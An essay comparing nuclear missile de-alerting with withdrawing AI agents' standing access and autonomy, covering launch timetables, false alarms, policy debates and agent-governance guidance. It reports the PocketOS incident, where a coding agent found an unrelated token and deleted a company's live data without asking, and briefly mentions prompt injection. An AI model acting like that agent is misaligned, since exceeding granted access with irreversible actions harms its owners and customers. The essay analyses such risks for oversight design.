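# Lessons from nuclear de-alerting for standing down autonomous AI agents

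## What it means to take a missile, or an AI agent, off alert

Nuclear de-alerting means making reversible changes to nuclear weapons, or to their supporting equipment, so that the weapons take longer to launch. The United States and Russia keep much of their long-range missile force ready to launch within minutes of an order. Since the Cold War ended, analysts and some retired commanders have urged both countries to de-alert these missiles, because a few minutes may be too short to tell a real attack from a false alarm. Successive US administrations have answered that de-alerting could make a crisis more dangerous, since each side might race to get its missiles ready again before the other.

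AI agents are AI models that pursue a task over many steps by using tools, accounts and networks. An agent can have the power to alter or delete things on a company's systems around the clock, including at hours when nobody needs it to. Its owners could reduce that power for a while and restore it later. They may be able to learn from the argument about nuclear de-alerting, which is some thirty years older, but only if the two cases are alike in the relevant ways, so it helps to define exactly what "alert" means in each.

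### From warning to launch

The case for slowing missile launches starts from the launch timetable. A well-known public version comes from a group convened by Global Zero, a movement to abolish nuclear weapons. The group included General James Cartwright, a former head of US Strategic Command, which directs American nuclear forces. Kristensen and McKinzie (2012) quote the group's figures in *Reducing Alert Rates of Nuclear Weapons*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR).

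Crews at US early-warning centres must judge daily whether sensor reports of missiles in flight are real, and they may have only three minutes to do so. If an attack looks real, senior commanders telephone the president and may have as little as thirty seconds to explain the options for a nuclear strike and their consequences. The president then has at most twelve minutes to decide before incoming warheads could cut the leadership off from its forces and destroy many of the weapons. Once an order arrives, crews in underground command posts have two minutes to launch their missiles from silos, and submarine crews have twelve. Kristensen and McKinzie give five minutes for silos and fifteen for submarines, but they count from when the president gives the order, not from when it arrives. The silo missiles are kept armed, fuelled and targeted, and they launch when they receive a short stream of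 computer signals. Their flight takes half an hour or less.

If every step took its maximum time, the group's figures would total seventeen and a half minutes for a silo missile and twenty-seven and a half for a submarine missile. An attacker's missile might take thirty minutes to arrive. The silo crews could therefore fire before the first warhead landed, which puts the president on a deadline. Launch on warning means firing in retaliation after sensors report an attack but before any warhead has landed. Its appeal is that a silo cannot move and the enemy knows where it is, so a missile still inside when the warheads arrive may never launch.

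A state can keep its missiles on alert, which is a condition of the weapon, without admitting to a policy of launch on warning. In 1998 the US defense secretary, William Cohen, wrote that the United States would not rely on launch on warning, but that an adversary could never be sure of this. A year earlier Igor Sergeyev, soon to become Russia's defence minister, had said that Russian missiles could launch within a few tens of seconds, and that only the missile forces could strike back while an aggressor's missiles were still in the air. Both countries had hundreds of missiles on alert at the time.

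De-alerting works on the last step of the timetable, between the order and the launch. Its effect on the earlier steps is indirect. If a missile needs a day of work before it can fly, no decision made in twelve minutes will get it out of its silo ahead of the incoming warheads, and the president gains nothing by deciding in twelve minutes. As far as that missile is concerned, the deadline disappears. (So, opponents would add, does the missile, if the attack was real.)

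### Degrees of readiness

In *De-alerting and De-activating Strategic Nuclear Weapons* (2001), Thomas Karas, an analyst at Sandia National Laboratories, a US weapons laboratory, defines de-alerting as lengthening the time it would take to launch nuclear weapons after a decision to do so. Possible methods include taking the warheads off the missiles, disabling the guidance or power supply, immobilising the silo doors, and building delays into the procedures of submarines at sea. Re-alerting means returning the weapons to launch-ready status.

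Such measures range from de-targeting to destroying the missile, launcher and warhead. In January 1994 the United States and Russia agreed to de-target their missiles by aiming them, day to day, at the open ocean. The missiles stayed on alert, since crews can reload the real coordinates within minutes, and Strategic Command accepted the idea as "an easy-to-reverse action with significant political potential". De-alerting falls between these extremes and overlaps with what arms controllers call deactivation, which means disabling weapons that are due for elimination. Karas found no technical line between the two. They differ in intention, because a de-alerted weapon is still part of a war plan and its owner may legitimately want to return it to service.

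Officials have not always used the term this way. When the Pentagon decided after its 2001 nuclear review to take warheads off missiles and hold them in reserve, a reporter asked whether that was de-alerting. J.D. Crouch, an assistant secretary of defense, said no, because the term usually referred to weapons marked for retirement, which is nearly the reverse of Karas's sense. Kristensen and McKinzie use "de-alerting" only for removing a weapon from alert status, for example by taking off its warhead, and "reducing operational readiness" for merely slowing the launch procedure. They concede that there are many grey areas. Karas's broader definition covers both, and it has the advantage of being based on time, which is what varies.

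Readiness also differs from survivability, the ability to withstand an enemy's first strike. The standard example of a survivable force is a missile submarine hidden at sea. Weapons can have either property without the other. Karas, who finished his draft in 1998, described Russian submarines that stood ready to fire from port, where an attacker could sink them, and observed that this vulnerability added to the pressure to launch early. Britain keeps one missile submarine on patrol at all times, but its government announced in 1998 that the submarine would routinely need days of notice before firing. Governments keep weapons on alert partly so that they can launch vulnerable missiles before an attack could destroy them, which Karas calls a survivability hedge.

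### Who keeps weapons on alert

*World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, estimates that the nine nuclear-armed states had about 9,745 warheads in their military stockpiles in January 2026. About 4,012 of these were deployed, meaning they were on missiles or at bases with operational forces. Between 2,100 and 2,200 were on high alert on ballistic missiles. Nearly all of those belonged to Russia and the United States. France and Britain had smaller numbers, and China and India may have begun to put a few warheads on high alert occasionally.

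Kristensen and Korda do not break down the alert total by country. The last detailed breakdown is for 2012, when Kristensen and McKinzie counted about 1,940 warheads on alert.

| State | Alert warheads, 2012 (Kristensen and McKinzie) | Deployed warheads, January 2026 (Kristensen and Korda) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 920 | 1,770 |
| Russia | 890 | 1,796 |
| France | 80 | 280 |
| United Kingdom | 48 | 120 |
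| China | 0 | 34 |
| India | 0 | 12 |
| Pakistan | 0 | 0 |
| Israel | 0 | 0 |
| North Korea | not listed | 0 |

The right-hand column is an upper limit on the number of weapons on alert. It includes about 500 American and Russian weapons at bomber bases, though neither country keeps its bombers on alert. In 2012, American crews would have needed up to a few days to load weapons onto their bombers. Without the bomber weapons and the hundred or so American bombs at bases in Europe, the two countries' total is nearly 3,000 warheads, all on ballistic missiles. Roughly seven in ten of those must be on alert if the overall estimate is right.

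The trend is uncertain. Kristensen and McKinzie counted a warhead as alert if it could be launched within "minutes or hours", but they included the British submarine even though it needs days of notice to fire. Official data have also become scarcer since New START, the last treaty under which Washington and Moscow exchanged figures on their deployed forces, expired in February 2026 without a replacement. Still, the 2012 study projected that the American alert force would shrink to about 790 warheads by 2018, and the newer total shows no sign of a general decline.

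For decades China stored its warheads apart from its missiles, and most of them remain in storage. But according to US Department of Defense assessments reported by Kristensen and Korda, China has loaded more than 100 missiles into new silos and is building the means to launch on warning. Its satellites can reportedly detect a long-range missile within ninety seconds of launch and get an alert to a command centre within three or four minutes, after which ground radars would probably confirm the missile's track. There is no public evidence that the silo missiles carry nuclear warheads, and China still says it would never use nuclear weapons first.

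### Agents, autonomy and access

There is no settled definition of an AI agent, as Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) acknowledges in its guidance for organisations that deploy them, *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Agents generally plan and act with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal that a user has set. A language model does the planning. An agent differs from a chatbot mainly in having tools, which turn the model's output into actions such as writing a file, changing a database or making a payment. IMDA published the framework in January and updated it on 20 May with new best practices and case studies, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026).

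IMDA distinguishes an agent's access from its autonomy, which people tend to conflate when they call an agent powerful. Access, or "action-space", covers which systems the agent can reach and whether it can only read them or also change them. An agent confined to a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, can affect nothing outside it. An agent that can use an ordinary computer and browser can do whatever a person could do with them. Autonomy is how much the agent may do before a person must approve. At the low end of the framework's scale, a person directs and approves every step. Further up, the agent must ask before significant steps, such as writing to a database, then only before critical ones, such as deleting it. At the top, it needs no approval, and people may audit its actions afterwards.

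*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), an essay that IMDA cites for its scale, argues that developers can choose how autonomously an agent operates without changing its capabilities or environment. If that is right, an organisation can reduce an agent's autonomy for a night or a month without replacing the model or rebuilding the systems around it.

Suppose a software company uses a coding agent during the day to fix faults and install the repairs on the live service its customers use. The agent holds production credentials, which let it change that service. In the evening, the engineers leave it a queue of tests to run until morning. The tests don't need the live service, but the agent still has the credentials. This is standing access, meaning credentials, tools or network routes that an agent holds all the time, whether or not its current task needs them. It goes against least privilege,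 an older rule in security engineering that a program should hold only the permissions its task requires. The company could reduce the agent's access by withdrawing the credentials at six o'clock and reissuing them at nine. Or it could reduce the agent's autonomy by leaving the credentials in place and requiring a person to approve any change to the live service, so that a change proposed at three in the morning would have to wait. Either is a stand-down, a planned and reversible reduction. Reversing it is restoration, the counterpart of re-alerting. Scrapping the agent for good would be closer to deactivation.

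Something similar went wrong in late April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses. Its founder, Jer Crane, had given a coding agent a routine task in a staging environment, a practice copy separate from the live system. SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* (2026) reports that a credential did not match, and the agent looked for a fix without asking anyone. It found a token, a string of characters that works as a key, in an unrelated file. It then deleted the storage volume that held the company's live data. TechRadar's *'It took 9 seconds'* adds that the cloud provider's interface carried out destructive commands without asking for confirmation. The backups were also lost because, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, they were in "the same failure path" as the data they protected. The outage lasted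 thirty hours.

Nobody had decided to give this agent access to the live system, but it had access because the key was somewhere it could look. A rule that a person must approve deletions might have stopped the agent, if the provider's system enforced the rule. The agent would also have been stopped if the key had not been there.

### What the two cases have in common, and a first difference

For both missiles and AI agents, people propose to change how much time and how many human decisions separate the trigger for an action from an effect that cannot be undone. Neither Karas nor IMDA draws this comparison, which is inferred from their separate accounts. In the launch timetable, the trigger is a warning, and the warning crew, the commanders on the telephone, the president and the launch crew must all act on it in a total of less than half an hour before a missile flies. At PocketOS, the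 trigger was a model's guess about how to repair a credential. No person acted on it, and the deletion took nine seconds.

A measure can add a human decision before a weapon or an agent acts without adding much time. The United States once kept 30 per cent of its bombers ready to take off at short notice. They were to fly to safety on warning but, Karas notes, to deliver their weapons only after further commands, which left room for another human decision. For an agent, an approval rule adds a decision but perhaps only a few seconds, if someone is at the keyboard. Withdrawing its credentials adds both, because getting them back takes time and someone has to decide to reissue them. A hurried decision may be worth little, even though a president who has heard a thirty-second briefing and an employee who clicks "approve" two hundred times a day are both formally in control. IMDA's concern about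 the employee is automation bias, the tendency to trust a system that has usually been right, and it recommends regular audits of whether human oversight still works.

The phrase "cannot be undone" fits missiles better than agents, because nobody can recall a ballistic missile, while most of what agents do is easy to reverse. Darwin AI's *How much freedom do we give AI agents* reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, studied the actions agents took through its programming interface and found that only 0.8 per cent were irreversible, such as an email to a customer. That share is small, but the number of actions is very large and growing. Whether an action is reversible can also depend on arrangements that have nothing to do with the agent. The deletion at PocketOS would have been a nuisance at a company with independent backups. Even at PocketOS, the cloud provider's chief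 executive helped to restore data, according to ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026). Owners of an agent, unlike owners of a missile, can therefore make its actions easier to reverse without slowing it down.

The comparison is also weaker when it comes to what triggers an action. A missile on alert forms no plans, however long it waits for an order. The trigger comes from sensors and people outside it, through a chain of command that its designers laid down in advance. An AI agent is given a goal by its owner but chooses its own steps, so it may decide to delete a particular volume in the course of its work without anyone ordering it to.

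Engineers de-alert a missile by lengthening one known path, from the launch order to the engine, and anyone who understands the missile can say where the delay is. An agent may have many paths to the same effect, including some its owners have never listed, like the token in the unrelated file. Removing the credentials it is supposed to have will not take it off alert if it can reach others. A missile also has no autonomy to reduce. De-alerting slows a weapon's response to human decisions, good or bad, while limiting an agent's autonomy adds a human decision where there was none.

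## The nuclear dispute: take weapons off alert, keep them ready, or buy time in other ways

After the Cold War, few people in Washington or Moscow expected a deliberate nuclear attack, yet both countries kept thousands of warheads ready to launch in response to one. Advocates of de-alerting concluded that the main remaining danger was a launch by mistake, and that making weapons take longer to launch would make one less likely. Their opponents reply that the ability to launch quickly is part of the reason nobody attacks. Some analysts share the advocates' worry but doubt that de-alerting is the solution, and would rather find other ways to give leaders more time to decide.

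### The case for slower weapons

The best-known argument for taking nuclear weapons off alert appeared in *Scientific American*. In *Taking Nuclear Weapons off Hair-Trigger Alert*, Blair, Feiveson and von Hippel (1997) asked why two countries at peace still had more than 5,000 warheads ready to fire at each other within half an hour.

Their answer starts with the targets each side planned to hit. Military planners on both sides still feared a surprise attack on their nuclear weapons and command centres. To deter one, they wanted to be able to strike back at all kinds of enemy military targets, including every nuclear installation. Such a counterattack would be about as large as a first strike, and neither side could count on having enough weapons left for it after an attack. So both prepared to fire before the enemy's warheads landed.

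Russia had more reason to launch quickly, because its General Staff evidently feared that only tens of its missiles could respond after a systematic American attack. It had 26 missile submarines but usually kept only two on patrol, and all but one or two of its forty-odd regiments of truck-mounted missiles sat in garages, where they were easier to destroy than missiles in silos. American, British and French submarines cruised about 2,000 miles from Moscow, which left Russia less than fifteen minutes to detect an attack, decide on a response and send the order. Its warning system was also deteriorating. Only a third of its modern radars worked, and at least two of the nine slots for its warning satellites were empty. Advocates of de-alerting believed that this weakness threatened Americans more than Russian strength did, and that every American missile on alert increased the danger.

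Blair and colleagues wanted the United States to move first. According to Karas's summary, they proposed that the US withdraw its most accurate warheads, immobilise its Minuteman silo missiles, and change its submarines' routine so that they would need about a day to prepare to fire. They argued that the weapons hidden at sea would still deter any nuclear attack and that Russia would probably follow.

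Their allies included Sam Nunn, a former senator who made the case with Blair in the Washington Post, and General George Lee Butler, who ran US Strategic Command until 1994. In an interview that Karas quotes, Butler recalled that planners had to work out how to destroy 80 per cent of the adversary's nuclear forces. They realised that they could not promise this if the president chose to ride out an attack, so they built a procedure that "powerfully biased the president's decision process" towards launching before the first warhead arrived.

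Fifteen years later Kristensen and McKinzie argued more bluntly that American and Russian missiles are on alert because of each other, so if both sides stood down, neither would need to be ready. They also estimated that if one side attacked while all the other's weapons were off alert, about 37 Russian warheads or 88 American ones would survive in their silos. Those 37 Russian warheads, fired at American cities, could cause upwards of 115 million casualties. They concluded that nothing an attacker could gain would be worth that, so deterrence does not depend on launching quickly.

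### Four false alarms

The advocates' main evidence is a series of occasions on which warning systems reported attacks that were not happening.

Early on 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack, showed a massive Soviet launch. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, says the screens showed 1,400 missiles. Alarms also sounded at other American defence sites (UPI 2019). According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, a technician had mistakenly put a training tape simulating a large Soviet attack into a NORAD computer, and the warning system passed the data on to much of the nuclear command network. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* gives a different apparent cause, the routine testing of an overworked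 computer system. Officers had doubts from the start, because relations with Moscow were fairly calm and radar sites reported no missiles. NORAD took eight minutes to conclude that no attack was under way. Marshal Shulman, a senior adviser at the State Department, later said that such false alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that the complacency about them disturbed him.

In another false alarm, on 3 June 1980, screens at American command posts showed two incoming missiles, then none, then 200. Bomber crews began to man their aircraft, and some Minuteman crews are believed to have received launch warnings, according to The Black Vault, a website that collects government documents. The erratic numbers made the error apparent, and investigators traced it to a faulty computer chip. After three incidents in May and June, Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that he considered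 the situation "very serious".

In September 1983, when relations between Moscow and Washington were very bad, the Soviet early-warning system wrongly reported that American missiles were on the way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had minutes to decide what to tell his superiors. He told them it was a false alarm, largely on a hunch. The system had mistaken sunlight reflecting off cloud tops for a missile launch.

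The article by Blair and colleagues opens with a false alarm on 25 January 1995, when Russian radar crews saw a rocket climbing from the coast of Norway. It was an American probe sent to study the northern lights. Norway had told the Russian authorities about the launch weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached the people who needed it. The radar crews knew that a missile from an American submarine in those waters could drop eight warheads on Moscow within fifteen minutes, and when the rocket's stages separated, it looked like several missiles. President Boris Yeltsin activated the electronic case from which he could order a nuclear launch, which no Russian leader had done in an emergency before, and conferred with his advisers by telephone. After about eight minutes, with only a few left before the deadline for a response, officers established that the rocket was heading far out to sea.

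Almost nobody disputes these events, but people draw opposite conclusions from them. In *Playing for Time on the Edge of the Apocalypse*, the former US nonproliferation envoy Christopher Ford (2010) describes this problem, which the political scientist Scott Sagan calls "the catch 22 of close calls". The alarms may show that the system catches its errors, or that two countries have only been lucky so far. Karas leans towards the calmer reading of 1995. Nobody outside Russia knows how close Yeltsin came to a wrong decision, but a rapid nuclear response to a single missile seems unlikely when there was no quarrel to explain an attack. However, Karas also cites the physicist Theodore Postol, who pointed out that a nuclear explosion on the rocket's path could have blinded the radars watching for American land-based missiles, so a single missile was not obviously harmless.

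Something different stopped the error each time: a second set of sensors in 1979, numbers that made no sense in 1980, one man's judgement in 1983, and the course of the rocket itself in 1995. A calm political climate helped in 1979 and 1995, but leaders could not count on that in a crisis. The errors of 1979 and 1995 each lasted about eight minutes, at least twice as long as warning crews have to judge a report, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (2016). A president working to the American timetable could have been well into his decision before anyone told him there was no attack.

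Nobody knows how likely a fatal error is. Science for Peace, a Canadian group, notes that if the chance of a wrong conclusion were only one per cent a year, the total risk over thirty years would exceed that of one pull of the trigger in Russian roulette. The arithmetic is right (about 26 per cent, against 17 for a six-shot revolver), but the one per cent is an assumption. Decades without a mistaken launch are consistent with that figure and with a much smaller one.

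Sagan's more general reason for pessimism, which Ford describes at length, comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow. Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable in organisations whose parts interact in ways nobody can fully predict and whose operations follow one another too quickly for people to improvise when something unexpected happens. Sagan thinks both features became more pronounced in the American nuclear command during the Cold War, as computers and better sensors made it possible to launch on warning. Adding another safeguard may not help, because it can interact with the other parts and may hide an error for longer. The 1979 alarm fits the theory fairly well, since a tape made to train the crews caused it. If Perrow and Sagan are right, de-alerting has an advantage over further checks on the warning system because it gives people back the time to improvise.

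### The case for staying ready

Bailey and Barish (1998), of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, examined whether keeping weapons on alert is dangerous. In *De-Alerting of U.S. Nuclear Forces*, they asked whether leaders get enough warning to tell a real attack from a false alarm, whether a weapon can fire without a series of deliberate steps, and whether an unauthorized person could obtain and use one. They found no clear evidence of a problem on any of these points.

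Much of Bailey and Barish's evidence concerns locks and personnel. The launch codes are kept in a safe that takes two people to open, or three in Russia, and the weapons themselves have codes or mechanical locks. General Eugene Habiger, then head of Strategic Command, visited Russian nuclear sites in 1997 and 1998 and called their security "excellent". Blair and colleagues had described demoralised crews short of food and housing, but according to Bailey and Barish, the people who look after the weapons live in closed towns with guaranteed amenities and earn a quarter more than their base pay.

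These safeguards are reassuring about theft and mutiny, but much less so about a false alarm. A president who believes a false warning has every right to order a launch, and the codes and two-person rules would work as designed and let the order through. Kristensen and McKinzie report that a congressional commission on American nuclear strategy rejected the phrase "hair-trigger alert" in 2009, but was particularly worried that a Russian president might hastily order a launch that was "deliberate but mistaken".

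Bailey and Barish rely mostly on Russian officers for evidence about the warning system. General Vladimir Dvorkin told an American audience in August 1997 that Russia depended mainly on the survival of its mobile missiles, not on launch on warning. That is hard to reconcile with the count by Blair and colleagues, in which nearly all the mobile missiles were in their garages. Bailey and Barish also note that some people thought the system worked as it should in 1995, when the Russians saw a launch and their leaders raised readiness in case it was an attack. After he retired, Habiger argued that de-alerting was a political decision and that neither technical obstacles nor the risks of re-alerting ruled it out.

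Bailey and Barish make a stronger case when they argue that de-alerting could invite attack. An enemy that had secretly kept a few weapons ready, or could ready its weapons sooner, might destroy many missiles in their silos before they could be launched. Warheads gathered at a few storage sites would be even more tempting targets. Weapons that survived the first attack but were not ready to fire might be lost in a second. The temptation to attack would be greatest in a crisis, when each side might race to re-alert before the other. Crews who never rehearse re-alerting will also be slow and make mistakes when they have to do it, but frequent rehearsals mean moving warheads often, which exposes them to accident and theft.

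Kristensen and McKinzie object that the Livermore conclusion appears to assume that the United States would de-alert and its adversary would not. This objection is only partly fair, because Bailey and Barish also consider an adversary who stands down and then cheats or re-arms faster. The two pairs differ on what such an adversary would gain, with Bailey and Barish focusing on the weapons it could destroy and Kristensen and McKinzie on the few dozen warheads it would fail to destroy.

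The Obama administration sided with opponents of de-alerting in 2010. As a candidate, Obama had promised to work with Russia to take nuclear weapons off hair-trigger alert, and the promise appeared on the White House website in early 2009 but was gone a few months later. In its Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon's periodic statement of nuclear policy, the administration considered reducing alert rates for silo missiles and keeping fewer submarines at sea. It rejected both steps because they might give an adversary "the incentive to attack before 're-alerting' was complete", an argument the Pentagon had made to Congress in 1999. The administration kept nearly all silo missiles on alert and left bombers off alert.

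Yet the same review recommended more work to prevent launches through accident or misperception and "to maximize the time available to the President". The administration shared this aim with advocates of de-alerting, but proposed to achieve it by modernising its command system and perhaps building a mobile land-based missile instead of taking weapons off alert. It also kept a reserve of warheads that crews could load onto missiles and bombers as a crisis worsened. Kristensen and McKinzie think this reserve undercuts the administration's reasoning, since an adversary could read that build-up as preparation for an attack just as easily as it could misread re-alerting.

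A surprising argument for keeping missiles on alert is that it gives a president more time. Keith Payne, an adviser to Strategic Command and a main architect of the Bush administration's 2001 nuclear review, made this argument at a congressional hearing in July 2012. He said that a silo missile held in reserve "gives the President the most time to consider options because it is prompt". General Cartwright's group, whose launch timetable opened the case for de-alerting, had said nearly the opposite, that missiles on alert impose "a severe constraint on presidential deliberation".

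Payne and Cartwright's group can both be right, because Payne's argument treats the president's deadline as fixed and the group's does not. Suppose a president has twenty-five minutes to respond. Payne's point is that a missile that takes two minutes to launch leaves twenty-three for thinking, while one that takes twenty leaves only five. Cartwright's group would reply that the deadline exists because the missile sits where the enemy can destroy it. A president who can rely on submarines at sea has no such deadline, however long the submarines take to launch.

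Payne's argument is stronger for delays of weeks than for delays of minutes. If a government needs a month to put warheads back on its missiles, it has to decide a month before it might want them, when it knows less. In a 1998 review, the British government used this argument against storing its submarines' warheads ashore, which it said "could force a government into earlier and hastier decision making". In the same review, it accepted a shorter delay by putting the patrolling submarine on days of notice.

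### Looking for time elsewhere

Karas took the advocates' fears seriously and still could not recommend their remedy. A false alarm is most dangerous in a crisis, when leaders half expect an attack. But a crisis is also when they would probably have put their weapons back on alert. De-alerting might therefore offer the least protection when it mattered most, although a compulsory delay could still give both sides a chance to gather information and talk. Whether a particular measure helped would depend on its details, and Karas set out five criteria for judging them:

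- Visibility: the other side should be able to see the change readily, since the purpose is to convince it that a sudden disarming attack is no longer possible.
- Expense: the cost and complexity of the measure, and of monitoring it, should not discourage either country from taking part.
- Survivability balance: the measure should not leave either side's forces more exposed to a disarming attack. Some weapons can become more vulnerable if enough others are safe, as American submarines were when the bombers came off alert in 1991.
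- Timing equivalence: both sides should need about the same time to re-alert, so that neither can finish early and strike while the other is still at work.
- Effect on treaties: the measure should help along the START treaties, under which the United States and Russia were reducing their long-range weapons, and not delay them.

For measures that take warheads off missiles he added a further condition, that the warheads should be no easier to steal than before.

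Karas looked at six kinds of measure and found none that convincingly met the criteria. Meeting one criterion can make it harder to meet another. Satellites can detect crews removing warheads from missiles, for example, but the warheads are easier to destroy once they are in a central store.

Karas says that the result also depends on how strictly one applies the test. If a few hundred survivable warheads are enough to deter anyone, it hardly matters whether the other side can re-alert a little faster or has hidden some missiles, because it would still face ruin if it attacked. Several measures then look acceptable. For someone who thinks deterrence takes thousands of warheads and a long list of targets, a small advantage in timing could be decisive. Karas suggested beginning with weapons that were due for elimination anyway, which nobody would need to re-alert, and working with Russia on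 better early warning.

Ford goes further and argues that the dispute should be about how much time leaders have to decide, not whether missiles are on alert. A missile that can be launched within minutes is worrying only if leaders also have very little warning and some reason to think that waiting would be worse. De-alerting is just one way to give them more time.

Ford sees two kinds of risk: that somebody will start a nuclear war on purpose, and that one will start by mistake. De-alerting may reduce the risk of a mistake but can make a deliberate attack more attractive, and the debate has stalled over this trade-off. Even hawks have disliked relying on launch on warning. The nuclear strategist Herman Kahn thought it basically "irresponsible", and Richard Perle, a Pentagon official under President Reagan, insisted in 1982 that it "is not and never has been U.S. policy". But Ford also takes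 seriously Blair's reply that the declared policy may not matter much, because if an attack would wreck the communications a president needs in order to retaliate, the president will be under pressure to fire before it lands.

So Ford would reduce the pressure to launch quickly, while letting the missiles stay as ready as they are now. He proposes command posts and communications that could survive an attack, together with defences against ballistic missiles, so that a president could wait to see whether the warheads were real. He thinks this would cut the risk of a mistake without making a deliberate attack more tempting.

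Sturdier communications do seem to have that virtue, but they cost money, and Karas notes that the militaries on both sides tended to choose more or better weapons instead. Missile defence is more doubtful. Kristensen and McKinzie found that Russian officials appeared to worry more about American defences than about the hundreds of Western warheads on alert. A defence that made an American president feel able to wait might therefore make a Russian president feel pressed to launch sooner.

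A simpler idea is to leave the weapons as they are and give up the option of launching on warning. A government would resolve to launch only after nuclear weapons had exploded on its territory. Science for Peace favours a policy of this kind and argues that it needs no verification, presumably because a country that will not act on a warning is safe from its own false alarms whether or not others believe its promise. The policy would also weaken the case for re-alerting in a crisis, because a state that has already decided to absorb a first strike gains little by readying vulnerable missiles just before the strike arrives.

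Karas also discusses this option and agrees that it would relieve the pressure on the side that adopted it. But it would do little to reassure an adversary, who would see the same missiles in the same silos and have only a promise to rely on. If the government also gave up the weapons it needs only for attacking other missiles, the adversary would have less reason to keep its own forces on alert. Military planners object that their forces and communications might not survive the wait, and that they would lose the chance to hit the enemy's remaining weapons. They also fear that a promise to wait would sound like a promise never to use nuclear weapons first. And because nothing physical has changed, a president who has promised not to launch on warning could still break the promise during the twelve minutes when it matters.

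### What the weapons are for

Much of the dispute is about what nuclear weapons have to do. Karas lists three purposes that alert has served in both countries: to ensure that enough missiles survive for retaliation, to destroy the other country's remaining nuclear weapons to limit the damage they could do, and to show that the country is willing to use its own.

If the weapons exist only to guarantee retaliation, the case for speed is weak, at least for the United States. The Pentagon told Congress in 2012 that even a Russian first strike could not prevent a devastating American reply, mainly because of the submarines at sea, so deterrence would survive even if the missiles in silos were slow to launch or were destroyed. Speed matters a great deal if the weapons are also meant to limit damage by destroying enemy missiles in their silos, because they have to hit before those missiles launch.

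Kristensen and McKinzie therefore say that advocates of de-alerting argue from deterrence and opponents from war-fighting. They point out that the American war plan of the time, "Strategic Deterrence and Global Strike", served both purposes. Their description is partly right, and Butler's account of the 80 per cent requirement supports it, but few opponents would accept it. Bailey and Barish write about deterrence throughout, and Payne told the Senate in 1998 that it was "far from obvious" that a relatively small arsenal could cover the targets needed to deter Russia, China and regional powers such as Iraq. These opponents see the ability to fight a nuclear war as part of what deters one. The two sides disagree about how much it takes to deter an enemy from attacking, and Karas doubted that any analysis could settle this to everyone's satisfaction.

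The wish to show resolve is harder for the advocates to answer. By the late 1990s Russia's conventional forces were in poor condition, and Karas suspected that it kept missiles on alert partly as a quiet threat to anyone tempted to take advantage. A delay before launch would weaken the threat, because an opponent could seize something quickly and bet that nobody would start a nuclear war to get it back. A government that wants its neighbours to be a little afraid of how fast a crisis could escalate would have a reason to keep some weapons on alert even if the United States had none. To that extent, the logic of alert is less circular than Kristensen and McKinzie claim.

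### Official policy in 2026

None of the three largest nuclear powers has adopted a policy of de-alerting its main missile force. The American position has changed little since 2010. In its 2022 review, the Biden administration kept the silo missiles on day-to-day alert and denied that they were on a hair trigger. It kept the ability to launch while under attack but said it did not rely on doing so, which is close to what William Cohen wrote in 1998.

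The Trump administration is revising its guidance to commanders on planning for nuclear war. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026), the new guidance will put more weight on tactical weapons and limited strikes. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told a conference in Omaha in August that he wanted to give the president "credible, rational nuclear options". NBC News has reported that the review will also put less emphasis on limiting damage by destroying an enemy's nuclear forces, which alarmed some members of Congress who want a larger arsenal. If that happens, one of the main arguments for fast silo missiles will weaken somewhat. But officials have not announced any change in alert levels, and a strategy of using a few weapons early may create new reasons to keep them ready.

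Russia's published doctrine, which President Putin revised in November 2024, allows a nuclear response once Russia has reliable data that ballistic missiles are heading for its territory or that of its allies. The president may fire before any warhead explodes but is not obliged to. Russia and the United States still account for nearly all the warheads on high alert, which suggests that practice remains close to doctrine in both countries.

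China still pledges never to use nuclear weapons first, but the Pentagon says it is building the means to launch on warning. Chinese officials could see launch on warning as consistent with this pledge, since the other side would already have fired. If the warning were false, however, China would have used nuclear weapons first without intending to.

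## The dispute over standing down AI agents: withhold access by default, keep agents running, or pause together

Organisations that use AI agents face a choice much like the one in the nuclear dispute. An agent with fewer permissions can do less harm, but it may also be slow to act when its owner needs it. Most writing on this choice comes from security engineers and AI companies, and they seldom present themselves as opposing camps. Some would give an agent access only while a task requires it. Others would rather let agents work with few interruptions and rely on monitoring and a quick way to stop them. A campaign to slow down AI development has drawn far more attention. People often think it is about agents already in use, but it mostly is not.

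### Withholding access until a task needs it

Withholding access has wide official support. It is the first principle in a guide to managing agents that accompanies the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. In the guide, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) extend the rule of least privilege. They argue that while a conventional program usually keeps the permissions it was installed with, an agent's permissions should change with its task, and someone should have to authorise any increase.

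Withholding access by default protects the owner no matter why an agent misbehaves. A model may guess wrongly, as the one at PocketOS did, or an attacker may hide instructions in a web page the agent reads (prompt injection). The agent can damage only what it can reach, so the owner does not have to foresee the mistake or notice it in time.

Developers have already built some default limits on access into their products. According to Bengio and colleagues, OpenAI's Codex coding agents start with no network access and can edit files only in their current workspace. Anthropic argues for restricting both files and network connections, because an agent under an attacker's control could use whichever was left open to get around the restriction on the other. But the company that deploys an agent often decides how much it can access. Huawei Cloud has warned users of OpenClaw, a fast-growing open-source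 agent, not to grant permissions "with a single click to save time".

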